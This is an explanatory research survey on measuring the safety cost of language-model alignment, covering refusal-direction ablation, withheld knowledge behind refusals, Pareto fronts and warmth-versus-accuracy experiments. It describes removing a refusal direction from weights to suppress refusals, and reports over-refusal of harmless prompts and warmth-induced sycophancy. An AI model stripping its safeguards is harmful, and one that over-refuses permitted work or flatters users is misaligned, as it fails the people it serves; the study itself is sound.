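Developers rarely release a copy of a model without safety training, so outsiders often lack a good reference model. This is a particular problem when comparing languages. A safety-trained model may give worse answers in Thai than in English because of its safety training, or because it was always worse at Thai.

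*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) separated these causes by comparing each of four open models with an altered copy. To make such a copy, a developer finds the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, then removes that direction from the weights. This suppresses refusals without further training. Any weakness in Thai that came from pretraining should appear in both versions.

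The test used 300 prompts in each of six languages, all harmless but dangerous-looking, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. GPT-5-mini judged which version gave the more helpful answer, and the altered copy's win rate measured how much helpfulness was lost to safety training. A win rate of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful, and a higher rate means the safety-trained model is less helpful. Answer length could have influenced the judge, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs of similar length.

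| Model | Cost in English (%) | Average difference in five other languages (points) | Same difference, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more for users of other languages than for English speakers. Their results clearly support this for only two of the four models, and Qwen3's cost was highest in English. Gemma's cost was below 50% in every language, so its safety-trained version gave the more helpful answers overall, though its advantage was smaller outside English.

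The altered copies match the originals reasonably well, but not perfectly. On ordinary multilingual tests, Llama's copy scored within about one point of the original, while Gemma's scored 2.5 points lower in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in the other five languages. This damage should make Gemma's copy win less often outside English, so it can't explain why the copy won more often there. The alteration removed only part of Llama's safety training. Llama's copy gave unsafe answers to 30% to 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 82% to 85% for Gemma's. Llama's differences between languages may be small partly because its copy was still fairly safe.

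Yoon and colleagues ran the same comparison on ordinary requests that should not trigger any safety behaviour. The gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap therefore came from how the models handled prompts that looked dangerous, although about a third of Gemma's had some other source.

They also trained two 8-billion-parameter models from the same pretrained Qwen3 model. Both were trained on 60,000 multilingual examples. The reference model was also trained on 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and 39.5% to 43.8% in four other languages. The altered copy of Qwen3-32B also showed the highest cost in English, but its cost in Chinese was only 1.8 points lower, compared with 16.4 points lower in the trained pair.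 The trained pair has a better reference model because that model wasn't trained on safety data. However, the two sets of 20,000 examples differ in language as well as content, so the reference model isn't a fully matched control.

### Lost or withheld ability

A refusal and a wrong answer can lower a test score by the same amount. But if a model refuses a question it could still answer correctly, the same weights may already support both safety and capability, and a model that refused more selectively might stay as safe without the lower score.

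In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models for withheld knowledge by asking them to match how people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa answered 864 opinion-survey questions. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and 12.4% of benign ones. Zahraei and colleagues call this difference of 11.5 percentage points a "safety tax", although it is a difference between two groups of questions rather than between a model before and after training.

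People reviewed 500 responses that the automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer. Correcting for this error reduced the average tax over all 26 models, including those without full alignment training, from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

The team estimated what a model might have answered from the probabilities it gave to each answer option at the start of a refusal. Suppose the options run from 1 to 4 and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, with nearly all the rest on words that begin a refusal. These become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when rescaled to add up to 1, and the average answer is 3.0. If the survey average is 3.3, the accuracy score is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.9.

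On sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. The difference is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it disappeared when Zahraei and colleagues widened the sensitive group from 29 questions to 222. The averages are also hard to interpret, because a model that spread its probability evenly over the options would score fairly well whenever the survey average was near the middle. On a more demanding test, most models' hidden answers showed little or no preference for the majority view in the country named in the prompt over majority views elsewhere.

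The results at each stage of training are stronger evidence. The table follows OLMo-32B, a model whose developers released a version from every stage.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused (%) | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 0.667 |

Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, refusals almost quadrupled while the accuracy of the remaining answers rose. Accuracy could have risen simply because the model stopped answering the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Zahraei and colleagues therefore compared only questions that the 7-billion-parameter version answered at all four stages. Accuracy on these questions still rose, from 0.513 after pretraining to 0.581 after DPO.

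They also reduced refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6% by asking how an average person of a given nationality would respond, instead of telling the model to imagine being that person. In another experiment, they strengthened or removed the internal direction associated with refusal as a model generated text. Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and with the direction removed, the model gave the answer its probabilities had favoured. At least some of the missing answers were therefore still in the model, which had refused to give them.

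Training for honesty can have a similar effect. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to admit when it did not know something about an image, but also became more likely to refuse when it did know the answer.

An ability can be hard to elicit even when the model doesn't refuse. On DROP, for example, most of the final InstructGPT model's performance loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

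### What to report

Anyone reporting an alignment tax should give enough detail for others to tell a real loss from noise, weaker safety training or a change in how the model responds. At a minimum, the report should include:

- The reference model, the prompt format and the score on every test, since an average can hide a large loss or exaggerate a tiny one.
- The level of safety reached on more than one test, preferably with the tax at several levels, and the KL divergence from the reference model on both safety and ability prompts.
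- Results from several training seeds. Adding test questions makes each model's score more precise, but doesn't show how much the score would change if the developer trained the model again.
- A confidence interval for the tax. If only the reference model answers b of n questions correctly and only the aligned model answers c correctly, the tax is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. With n = 500, b = 30 and c = 15, the tax is 3 points and the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6.
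- The tax under at least one other prompt, such as one with worked examples or different wording, with the reference model tested in the same way.
- The effect of brief retraining on the missing ability. A model that never had the ability should receive the same few examples as a control. If the aligned model recovers much faster than the control, its weights probably still held most of what it seemed to have lost.

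## Estimating the best achievable combinations of two traits

An alignment tax is a comparison of only two models, and a third model might score higher than the aligned one on both traits. To check, an investigator can train many models that balance the traits differently and identify the best combinations of scores. These combinations are an estimate of the Pareto front.

### Training one model for each weighting

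The standard method is scalarization, which means training on a weighted sum of two objectives. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses for the two traits (lower is better), training minimises

wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂,

where the weighting w is between 0 and 1. Estimating a front then takes four steps:

1. Choose several values of w, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
2. For each value, train models with several learning rates, and ideally vary other settings too.
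3. Score every model on both traits, using prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the settings.
4. Discard every model that another model dominates. The remaining models form the estimated front.

Xin and colleagues used nine weightings and six learning rates for their translation models, so each front required 54 training runs. They applied each weighting by drawing a share w of the training examples from one language and the rest from the other, which gives the same loss on average as multiplying each language's loss by its weight.

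Equal weights do not give two traits equal influence if their losses have different scales. Xin and colleagues trained models to label objects and estimate depth in street scenes. The labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best compromises came from labelling weights below 0.2. An investigator who tried only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would have missed most of those compromises.

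Evenly spaced weightings can also produce models that bunch together on one part of the front. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects this by measuring how much of the front lies between neighbouring weightings. Suppose an investigator trains five models with weightings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the distances between neighbouring models' scores are 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.06. The front is 0.40 long, and three quarters of it lies between the weightings 0.5 and 0.75, so most of the next runs should go there. The method repeats this cycle of training and measuring. In tests that included language-model alignment, it covered the front more evenly than rival methods with the same training budget.

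### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Even a fine grid of weightings can miss part of a front. Suppose only three models are attainable, with the scores below (higher is better).

| Model | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Weighted sum at w = 0.5 | Largest weighted shortfall at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.175 |

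All three are on the front, since none dominates another. With a weight of w on the first trait, A's weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.9 − 0.6w, so the larger of the two is always at least 0.6. C's is always 0.55, so no weighting selects it. This is because C lies below the straight line from A to B, where the front curves inward. If a whole front curves inward, which *ParetoHqD* (2025) warns may happen in language-model alignment, weighted sums find only its two ends.

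The constraint method avoids this problem by maximising one trait while requiring the other to reach some minimum. If trait 2 must be at least 0.5, only B and C qualify, and C is the best choice because it is better on trait 1. Raising the minimum in small steps traces the whole front, whatever its shape. However, this can be hard to do with ordinary training. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define the front between accuracy and fairness this way, but both measures change abruptly whenever a prediction flips, so training has no useful gradient. They therefore train on a weighted sum of smoother substitutes.

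The Chebyshev method (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point (z₁, z₂), made up of the best score for each trait taken separately. If a model scores s₁ and s₂, training minimises the larger of its two weighted shortfalls:

max[w(z₁ − s₁), (1 − w)(z₂ − s₂)].

In the example, the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9). With equal weights of 0.5, A's larger weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and C's is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, so this method selects C.

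The maximum in this formula has a kink where the two shortfalls are equal. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that this makes gradient training slow, with the number of steps growing as 1/ε² for an error of ε. A smoothed version helps, and it was the most reliable method on strongly inward-curving fronts in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark with several objectives. The ideal point in that benchmark was unknown and had to be estimated during training.

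These considerations matter only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Chebyshev method to evolve harnesses, the software through which an AI agent uses its tools. On one coding benchmark, the estimated front contained two harnesses in early generations, but by the last generation a single harness was best on both objectives.

### Weighted sums in theory and practice

Hu, Xian and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) that weighted sums can miss good compromises even in a simple network. Their network is linear, with a shared layer of width q and a separate output for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, the network can reach the lowest possible loss on every task at once, so the front is a single point. If q is smaller, the tasks must share limited capacity in that layer, and improving one can worsen another.

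In both the narrowest case (q = 1) and the case one short of enough width (q = k − 1), the attainable set consists of 2ᵏ⁻¹ curved surfaces. A balanced compromise can lie in a valley where several of these surfaces meet. Whatever the weights, some point further up one of the slopes then has a better weighted sum.

For q = 1, the paper also shows that weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of the tasks' best linear predictions can be chosen so that no two are negatively correlated. Otherwise, under mild assumptions about the front's shape, weighted sums miss part of it. With two tasks, reversing one sign is always enough, so weighted sums reach the whole front in this network. Three tasks whose predictions are all negatively correlated with one another fail the condition. The proof is therefore mainly a warning about balancing three or more traits, although nonlinear networks might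 have the same problem with two.

To test the theory, Hu, Xian and colleagues trained networks with q = 1 to predict three of the forces in a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random weightings of the three tasks, and the resulting models clustered at the edges of the front and did well on only one or two tasks. Two specialised optimisers, which adjust the balance between tasks during training, produced compromises in the middle of the front that none of the random weightings had produced.

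They also suggest choosing between two models at random for each input. In the example above, using A half the time and B half the time gives average scores of (0.6, 0.6), which dominates C. If random mixing is allowed, the front never curves inward, so weighted sums can reach every point on it. But each reply still comes from a model that is poor at one of the traits, so a user who needs both in the same reply may prefer C.

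Some language-model training may avoid the problem without random mixing. Jiang and colleagues show that when each objective is a reward minus a KL penalty, every point on the front can be reached with some weighting of the objectives. Their proof describes a model by how often it takes each action in each situation, which turns a difficult optimisation problem into one with a unique best answer for each weighting. But the proof assumes that the model can represent any pattern of behaviour, which a real network with limited capacity can't do.

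In practice, well-tuned weighted sums have been hard to beat. Xin and colleagues tested five specialised optimisers on translation, and the results all fell on the same front that weighted sums had already reached. Most of the optimisers hardly changed the balance between tasks during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. Those that needed a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. These results don't contradict the proof, which concerns much simpler networks. Hu, Xian and colleagues point out that nobody has a theory of why weighted sums work so well in modern networks.

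Later results are more favourable to specialised optimisers, but mainly in comparison with equal weights. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) tuned each method by grid search. Most of the newer optimisers beat equal weights when a model had to classify one handwritten digit and redraw another that overlapped it, but not when the two tasks were alike. On street scenes, the optimisers had an advantage only after Gama and Grassi added a third task, and it grew when they increased the number of object types. They also found that well-chosen fixed weights could compete with the specialised optimisers.

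*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of weights can matter. On a three-task version of the street scenes, a model with equal weights was on average 10.62% worse than separate models for each task. The best of 20 weightings was 1.42% better than the separate models, while GradNorm, a specialised optimiser, was 12.11% worse. A claim that a new method beats "weighted sums" therefore means little if only equal weights were tested.

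### One model for every weighting

Instead of training dozens of large language models, which is expensive, an investigator can train one model that takes the weighting as an input and trace the front by changing that input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* does this by putting an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt. During training, the weighting in the prompt varies and the reward changes to match. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some at full helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws at equal weights, and refused to answer at full harmlessness.

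Training this 7-billion-parameter model took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models, and its front was as good or better. Taufiq and colleagues report a similar saving for fairness. Their single model took about 105 minutes to train, while each of the 40 separate models used to make a front took about 100 minutes.

This approach depends on training the conditioned model with a suitable range of weightings. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that training on near-equal weightings worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but left the model with almost no range between humour and helpfulness. Drawing more weightings from the extremes restored that range. The paper's final method searches during training for the weightings the model handles worst and trains on those more often. Without such precautions, a conditioned model could make a front look smaller than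 it is.

Another shortcut, Rewarded Soups, is to train one model for each trait and average their parameters, using wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂ in place of a model trained at weighting w. This needs only two training runs for two traits, and took 18.53 GPU hours in the same comparison. But the averaged models are not themselves optimised, so they may fall short of the front.

### Averaging a model before and after alignment

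The same kind of averaging can show whether an aligned model was on the front. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, began with a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. They repeatedly generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one a reward model scored highest, and trained the model on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

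The averaged model has parameters (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ and θ are the parameters before and after this training. Lin and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting front with those from other ways of limiting forgetting, including early stopping, low-rank adapters and penalties for changing the parameters. Averaging gave a better front than nearly all of them. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when the replay used four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

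Lin and colleagues found that averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the ability scores, so the fully trained model was not on the front. They suggest that the lower layers contain features useful for both purposes, and that averaging combines the different features each model relies on. They then chose a separate averaging ratio for each part of the network, which improved the front further.

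*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) used averaging to study a different loss, that of calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, instruction tuning raised this error from 0.02 to 0.53 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. The pretrained model was therefore better on both measures.

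Blending the two versions often gave a better model than either. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, using a blend 70% of the way to the instruction-tuned model for GPQA and 90% of the way for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Pretrained accuracy (%) | Instruction-tuned accuracy (%) | Blend accuracy (%) | Instruction-tuned calibration error | Blend calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
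| GPQA | 31.5 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 0.320 | 0.065 |
| BBH | 46.5 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 0.198 | 0.074 |

The 0.3-point accuracy gain on BBH could easily be noise, and the best of several blends will tend to look better than it is. But the calibration gains are large, and on MMLU-Pro the best blends of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models beat the instruction-tuned versions by more than 4 points of accuracy. An even blend also worked well across tests, so the result doesn't depend entirely on selecting the best blend.

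The aligned model's mix of accuracy and calibration was therefore not one of the best achievable combinations. A better model was available without further training, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the model was trained.

Blending did not remove every conflict. As the blend moved towards the instruction-tuned model, instruction-following improved but calibration on MMLU-Pro got worse. Toxicity rose as the blend moved away from that model. An aligned model that is off the front for accuracy and calibration could still be on the front for instruction-following and calibration.

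### Comparing fronts by hypervolume

Researchers often summarise a front in one number, its hypervolume. With two traits, this is the area of all score combinations that lie above a chosen reference point and that at least one model matches or beats.

Suppose the reference point is (0.5, 0.5) and the front contains models at (0.6, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.7). The first covers a rectangle with area 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the second covers 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The rectangles overlap by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the hypervolume is 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.08.

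Adding a model at (0.75, 0.85) raises the hypervolume to 0.1025, the total area of three vertical strips (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.2). The new model dominates neither of the old ones, since the first is still better on trait 2 and the second is still better on trait 1. A method can therefore raise the hypervolume by filling a gap in the front, without showing that any earlier compromise was avoidable.

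The choice of reference point can also change which front looks better. A single model at (0.75, 0.75) has a hypervolume of 0.0625, less than the 0.08 of the original pair. If we move the reference point to (0.58, 0.68), the single model's hypervolume is 0.0119 and the pair's is 0.0084. It is safer to fix the reference point before seeing the results and to publish the individual scores.

### Noise and unequal tuning

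Measured scores contain noise, and discarding dominated models tends to keep the lucky ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the best-scoring of K candidates overstates its true quality:

(1 − h²)σκ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates, κ is about 1.54, so if σ is 1 point and h² is 0.5, the winner's score is about 0.77 points too high on average.

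Rescoring the chosen model on fresh prompts removes this bias from its score, but only retraining with new seeds can show whether the training run was lucky.

Noise alone can produce a few non-dominated models that look like a trade-off, as in the earlier example of 100 models with random scores. It also inflates hypervolume, because an upward error in a score adds area, while a neighbouring model can cover the area lost to a downward error.

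For this reason, *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) judges methods by their noise-free scores, which are available only in artificial problems. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, adds that an evaluation should count how much is lost when noisy scores lead to choosing the wrong model.

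Unequal tuning can have a larger effect than noise. On CelebA, where models predict 40 attributes of faces, Xin and colleagues found that published error rates for the same optimiser, MGDA, ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. In their own tuned comparison, the test error was 9.23% for weighted sums and 9.53% for MGDA. Weighted sums had an error of only 8.73% on the validation data used to choose settings, so comparing that figure with MGDA's test error would have widened the gap from 0.30 to 0.80 percentage points.

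It is hard to tell whether a method has moved the front, meaning the set of best achievable combinations of two traits. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce the training penalty for harming one trait when the other traits gain enough, so that training can pass through a temporary loss. An AI judge gave their 8-billion-parameter model 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, against 5.18 and 8.87 for a rival that combines the traits' gradients. The new model scored higher on both, but the main comparison didn't include models trained separately on a range of weighted sums. The error margins also cover only differences between prompts, not between training runs. The method may have moved the front, or it may have found a point that a well-tuned weighted sum could also reach.

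In a fair comparison, each method gets the same number of training runs and an equally thorough search of learning rates and other settings. If the new front is still ahead with new prompts and seeds, the improvement probably comes from the method.

### How far the true front could be

Taufiq and colleagues developed confidence intervals for the front between accuracy and fairness. One of their fairness measures is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction, such as approving a loan. For each accuracy level, the front is the smallest difference that any model of the chosen type can achieve while being at least that accurate.

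One side of the interval is fairly easy to find. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on n = 2,000 fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(log(2/α)/(2n)), which is about 3 percentage points for α = 0.05, so we can take 82% as a lower limit on its true accuracy. Suppose also that a similar calculation gives 0.10 as an upper limit on the difference between groups. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so with at least 95% confidence, some model can achieve 82% accuracy with a difference of no more than 0.10. The tested model is itself an example, so this holds even if it was badly trained.

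The lower limit on achievable unfairness is harder to estimate, because a better model may exist that nobody has trained. The limit has to include an unknown gap, Δ, between the trained model's unfairness and the lowest possible at the same accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ by training two more models in the ordinary way. If either does better than the original, they lower the limit by the largest improvement. This changed 2 of the 12 curves in their main results. They also prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grows, provided some technical assumptions hold and training finds the best model of its type, which is hard to check for a large neural network.

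The intervals were still useful for finding poor compromises. About 45% of the models from one adversarial training method were worse than the interval allowed, which means better models were available. Almost no model from any method was better than the interval allowed, so the estimates of Δ were plausible. But a new method could still find a better model that all the tested methods missed.

Every estimated front is therefore an inner bound on the trait combinations that models can achieve. Apart from measurement noise, the true front passes through the measured models or lies beyond them, and further training runs can move the estimate outward but not inward.

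## Using control training runs: does warmth make models less accurate?

An estimated Pareto front can show that a better combination of two traits was available, but not why a particular training run lowered one of them. Training a model to be warm, for example, teaches it a new style, but the model also learns from a new set of conversations, and any extra training can disturb abilities it already had. To separate these effects, an investigator needs a matched control, a training run that differs only in the trait under study.

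A neutral control trains the model on the same examples without the trait, while an opposite-trait control reverses the trait, such as by replacing warm responses with cold ones. Two teams used different controls to study whether warmth makes language models less accurate, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 responses in these conversations in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

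The researchers tested each model before and after training on trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (part of MASK, a test of honesty). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The share of wrong answers rose by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the test and the model. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits only the worse combinations of model and prompt.

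*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the results for each model. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User suggests a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
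| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |
| Mistral Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |

All five models lost accuracy, but only three lost more when the user was sad. The smallest model lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but 13 points when the user was sad.

### Four checks on the result

To check whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in general, Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%, but no other score fell by more than 3 points. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Llama 8B's drop may be partly due to answers in the wrong format. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*,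 avoided multiple-choice tests for their main results because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the answer format.

General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, MMLU and GSM8K require answers in a fixed format, while the four main tests were conversational. Training on old chat transcripts could, for reasons unrelated to warmth, have made conversational answers worse without affecting MMLU and GSM8K scores.

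Answer length could also have affected these results. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer, so longer answers had more chances to be marked correct. In the regression, each extra 100 characters went with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character gap accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the regression still showed that warmth training raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

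In the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. On plain questions, for example, cold training raised Qwen's error rate by 1.22 points and lowered Llama 70B's by 7.14 points. The cold models also made consistently fewer errors than the warm models, a difference that was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

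The cold and warm runs used identical settings for Qwen and Llama, but not for GPT-4o. Cold training of GPT-4o was unstable, so the team lowered the learning-rate multiplier for that run from 0.25 to 0.1. A lower learning rate usually changes a model less, so the cold GPT-4o might have kept its accuracy for that reason alone.

Refusals also complicate the Llama comparison, because Ibrahim and colleagues left them out of the accuracy scores on most tests. Across all versions of the medical questions, the original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 prompts and the cold model refused 710, but the warm model refused only 50. The warm model's score therefore includes several hundred prompts that the other two refused, and these may have been harder. Even if the warm model got all of them wrong, they would add only about 4 points to its medical error rate. Qwen rarely refused medical questions in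 any version, so refusals can't explain its results.

GPT-4o wrote the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones instead of starting again from the originals. Any factual mistakes introduced in the warm rewrite should therefore appear in both datasets, so they are unlikely to explain why only the warm models became less accurate.

For the last check, the team put the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation, instead of training the models on warmth. Qwen 32B lost 4.06 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9.34 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Llama 70B gained 4.44 points on plain questions but lost 3.71 when the user was sad and suggested a wrong answer. Damage from training can't explain these losses. But the comparison was with the same models without these instructions, so some of the change could come from adding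 any long prompt.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with almost the same warmth prompt and compared it with a short prompt that forbids emotional language. Llama 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74.3% to 57.9%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 82.0% to 80.9%. On TriviaQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.2% and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Asking for warmth can clearly lower accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and the test.

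Activation steering is another way to change a trait without training. It adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses an older 7-billion-parameter model. Steering towards warmth raised its warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and barely changed its sycophancy score, which went from 85.0 to 84.5. Steering away from sycophancy cut the sycophancy score to 46.0, but warmth also fell to 26.5. The increase in warmth was small and sycophancy was already high, so a stronger push towards warmth might have had a different effect.

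### What each control isolates

Suppose D is the change in accuracy from training on the conversations with their original responses. Let W be the further change from making those responses warm, and C the further change from making them cold. Then:

- warm model − original model = D + W
- cold model − original model = D + C
- warm model − cold model = W − C
- warm model − neutral model = W

A cold control removes D from the comparison, but the result still combines the effects of the two styles. For example, the warm Llama 70B scored 11.9 points below the cold one on plain questions. Warmth may have lowered the score by 11.9 points while coldness had no effect. Then D is +7.1, so the conversations themselves improved the model. Or warmth may have had no effect while coldness raised the score by 11.9 points. Then D is −4.8, so the conversations caused the warm model's whole loss. Comparing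 the warm and cold models isn't enough to tell which of these cases, or the many in between, is correct.

Training a neutral control model on the same conversations, with the responses unchanged, measures D directly. Subtracting the neutral model's score from the warm model's gives the effect of warmth.

### Adding a neutral control

Shi and colleagues built a ShareGPT dataset about ten times as large, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained each model on the original responses, on warm rewrites, and on "adaptive" rewrites whose tone depended on the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests both teams used.

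| Test | Model | Original | Unrewritten | Warm | Effect of data and training (D) | Effect of warmth (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 64 | 60 | −2 | −4 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 54 | 49 | 45 | −5 | −4 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49 | 35 | 44 | −14 | +9 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 65 | −9 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 8B | 82 | 73 | 76 | −9 | +3 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73 | 70 | 71 | −3 | +1 |

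Training on the unrewritten conversations accounts for the entire loss on TruthfulQA. Without the neutral control, an investigator would have seen Llama fall from 74% to 65% after warmth training and probably blamed warmth. Medical questions show a similar pattern. On MedQA, warmth lowered scores by 1 point for Llama and Qwen and raised them by 1 point for DeepSeek, while training on the unrewritten data lowered them by 2, 3 and 10 points respectively.

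Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while most of the tests ask single questions. They also say that training without any change of tone did at least as much damage as warmth training. That is true on TruthfulQA, but on TriviaQA warmth training lowered the accuracy of two of the three models, Llama and Qwen, by 4 points more than training without a change of tone did. This is close to the 4.9 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on the same test.

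These differences could be due to chance. The TriviaQA test had 500 questions. If the two Llama models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.64 × 0.36/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 2. The models answered the same questions, so the true interval is probably narrower.

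Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty, and Shi and colleagues report only one result for each version of each model. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A difference of 4 points would then be common even if warmth had no effect. DeepSeek's gain of 9 points is harder to explain by the choice of questions, but an unusually bad run of the neutral model could have contributed to it.

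The TruthfulQA results are more informative because, with 790 questions, the same calculation gives a margin of about 5 points. A true loss of 8.4 points, the size Ibrahim and colleagues reported, would be hard to reconcile with differences of 0, +3 and +1. However, Shi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two answers, while Ibrahim and colleagues marked free text. A warm model might recognise the right option but state it less firmly or clearly in conversation.

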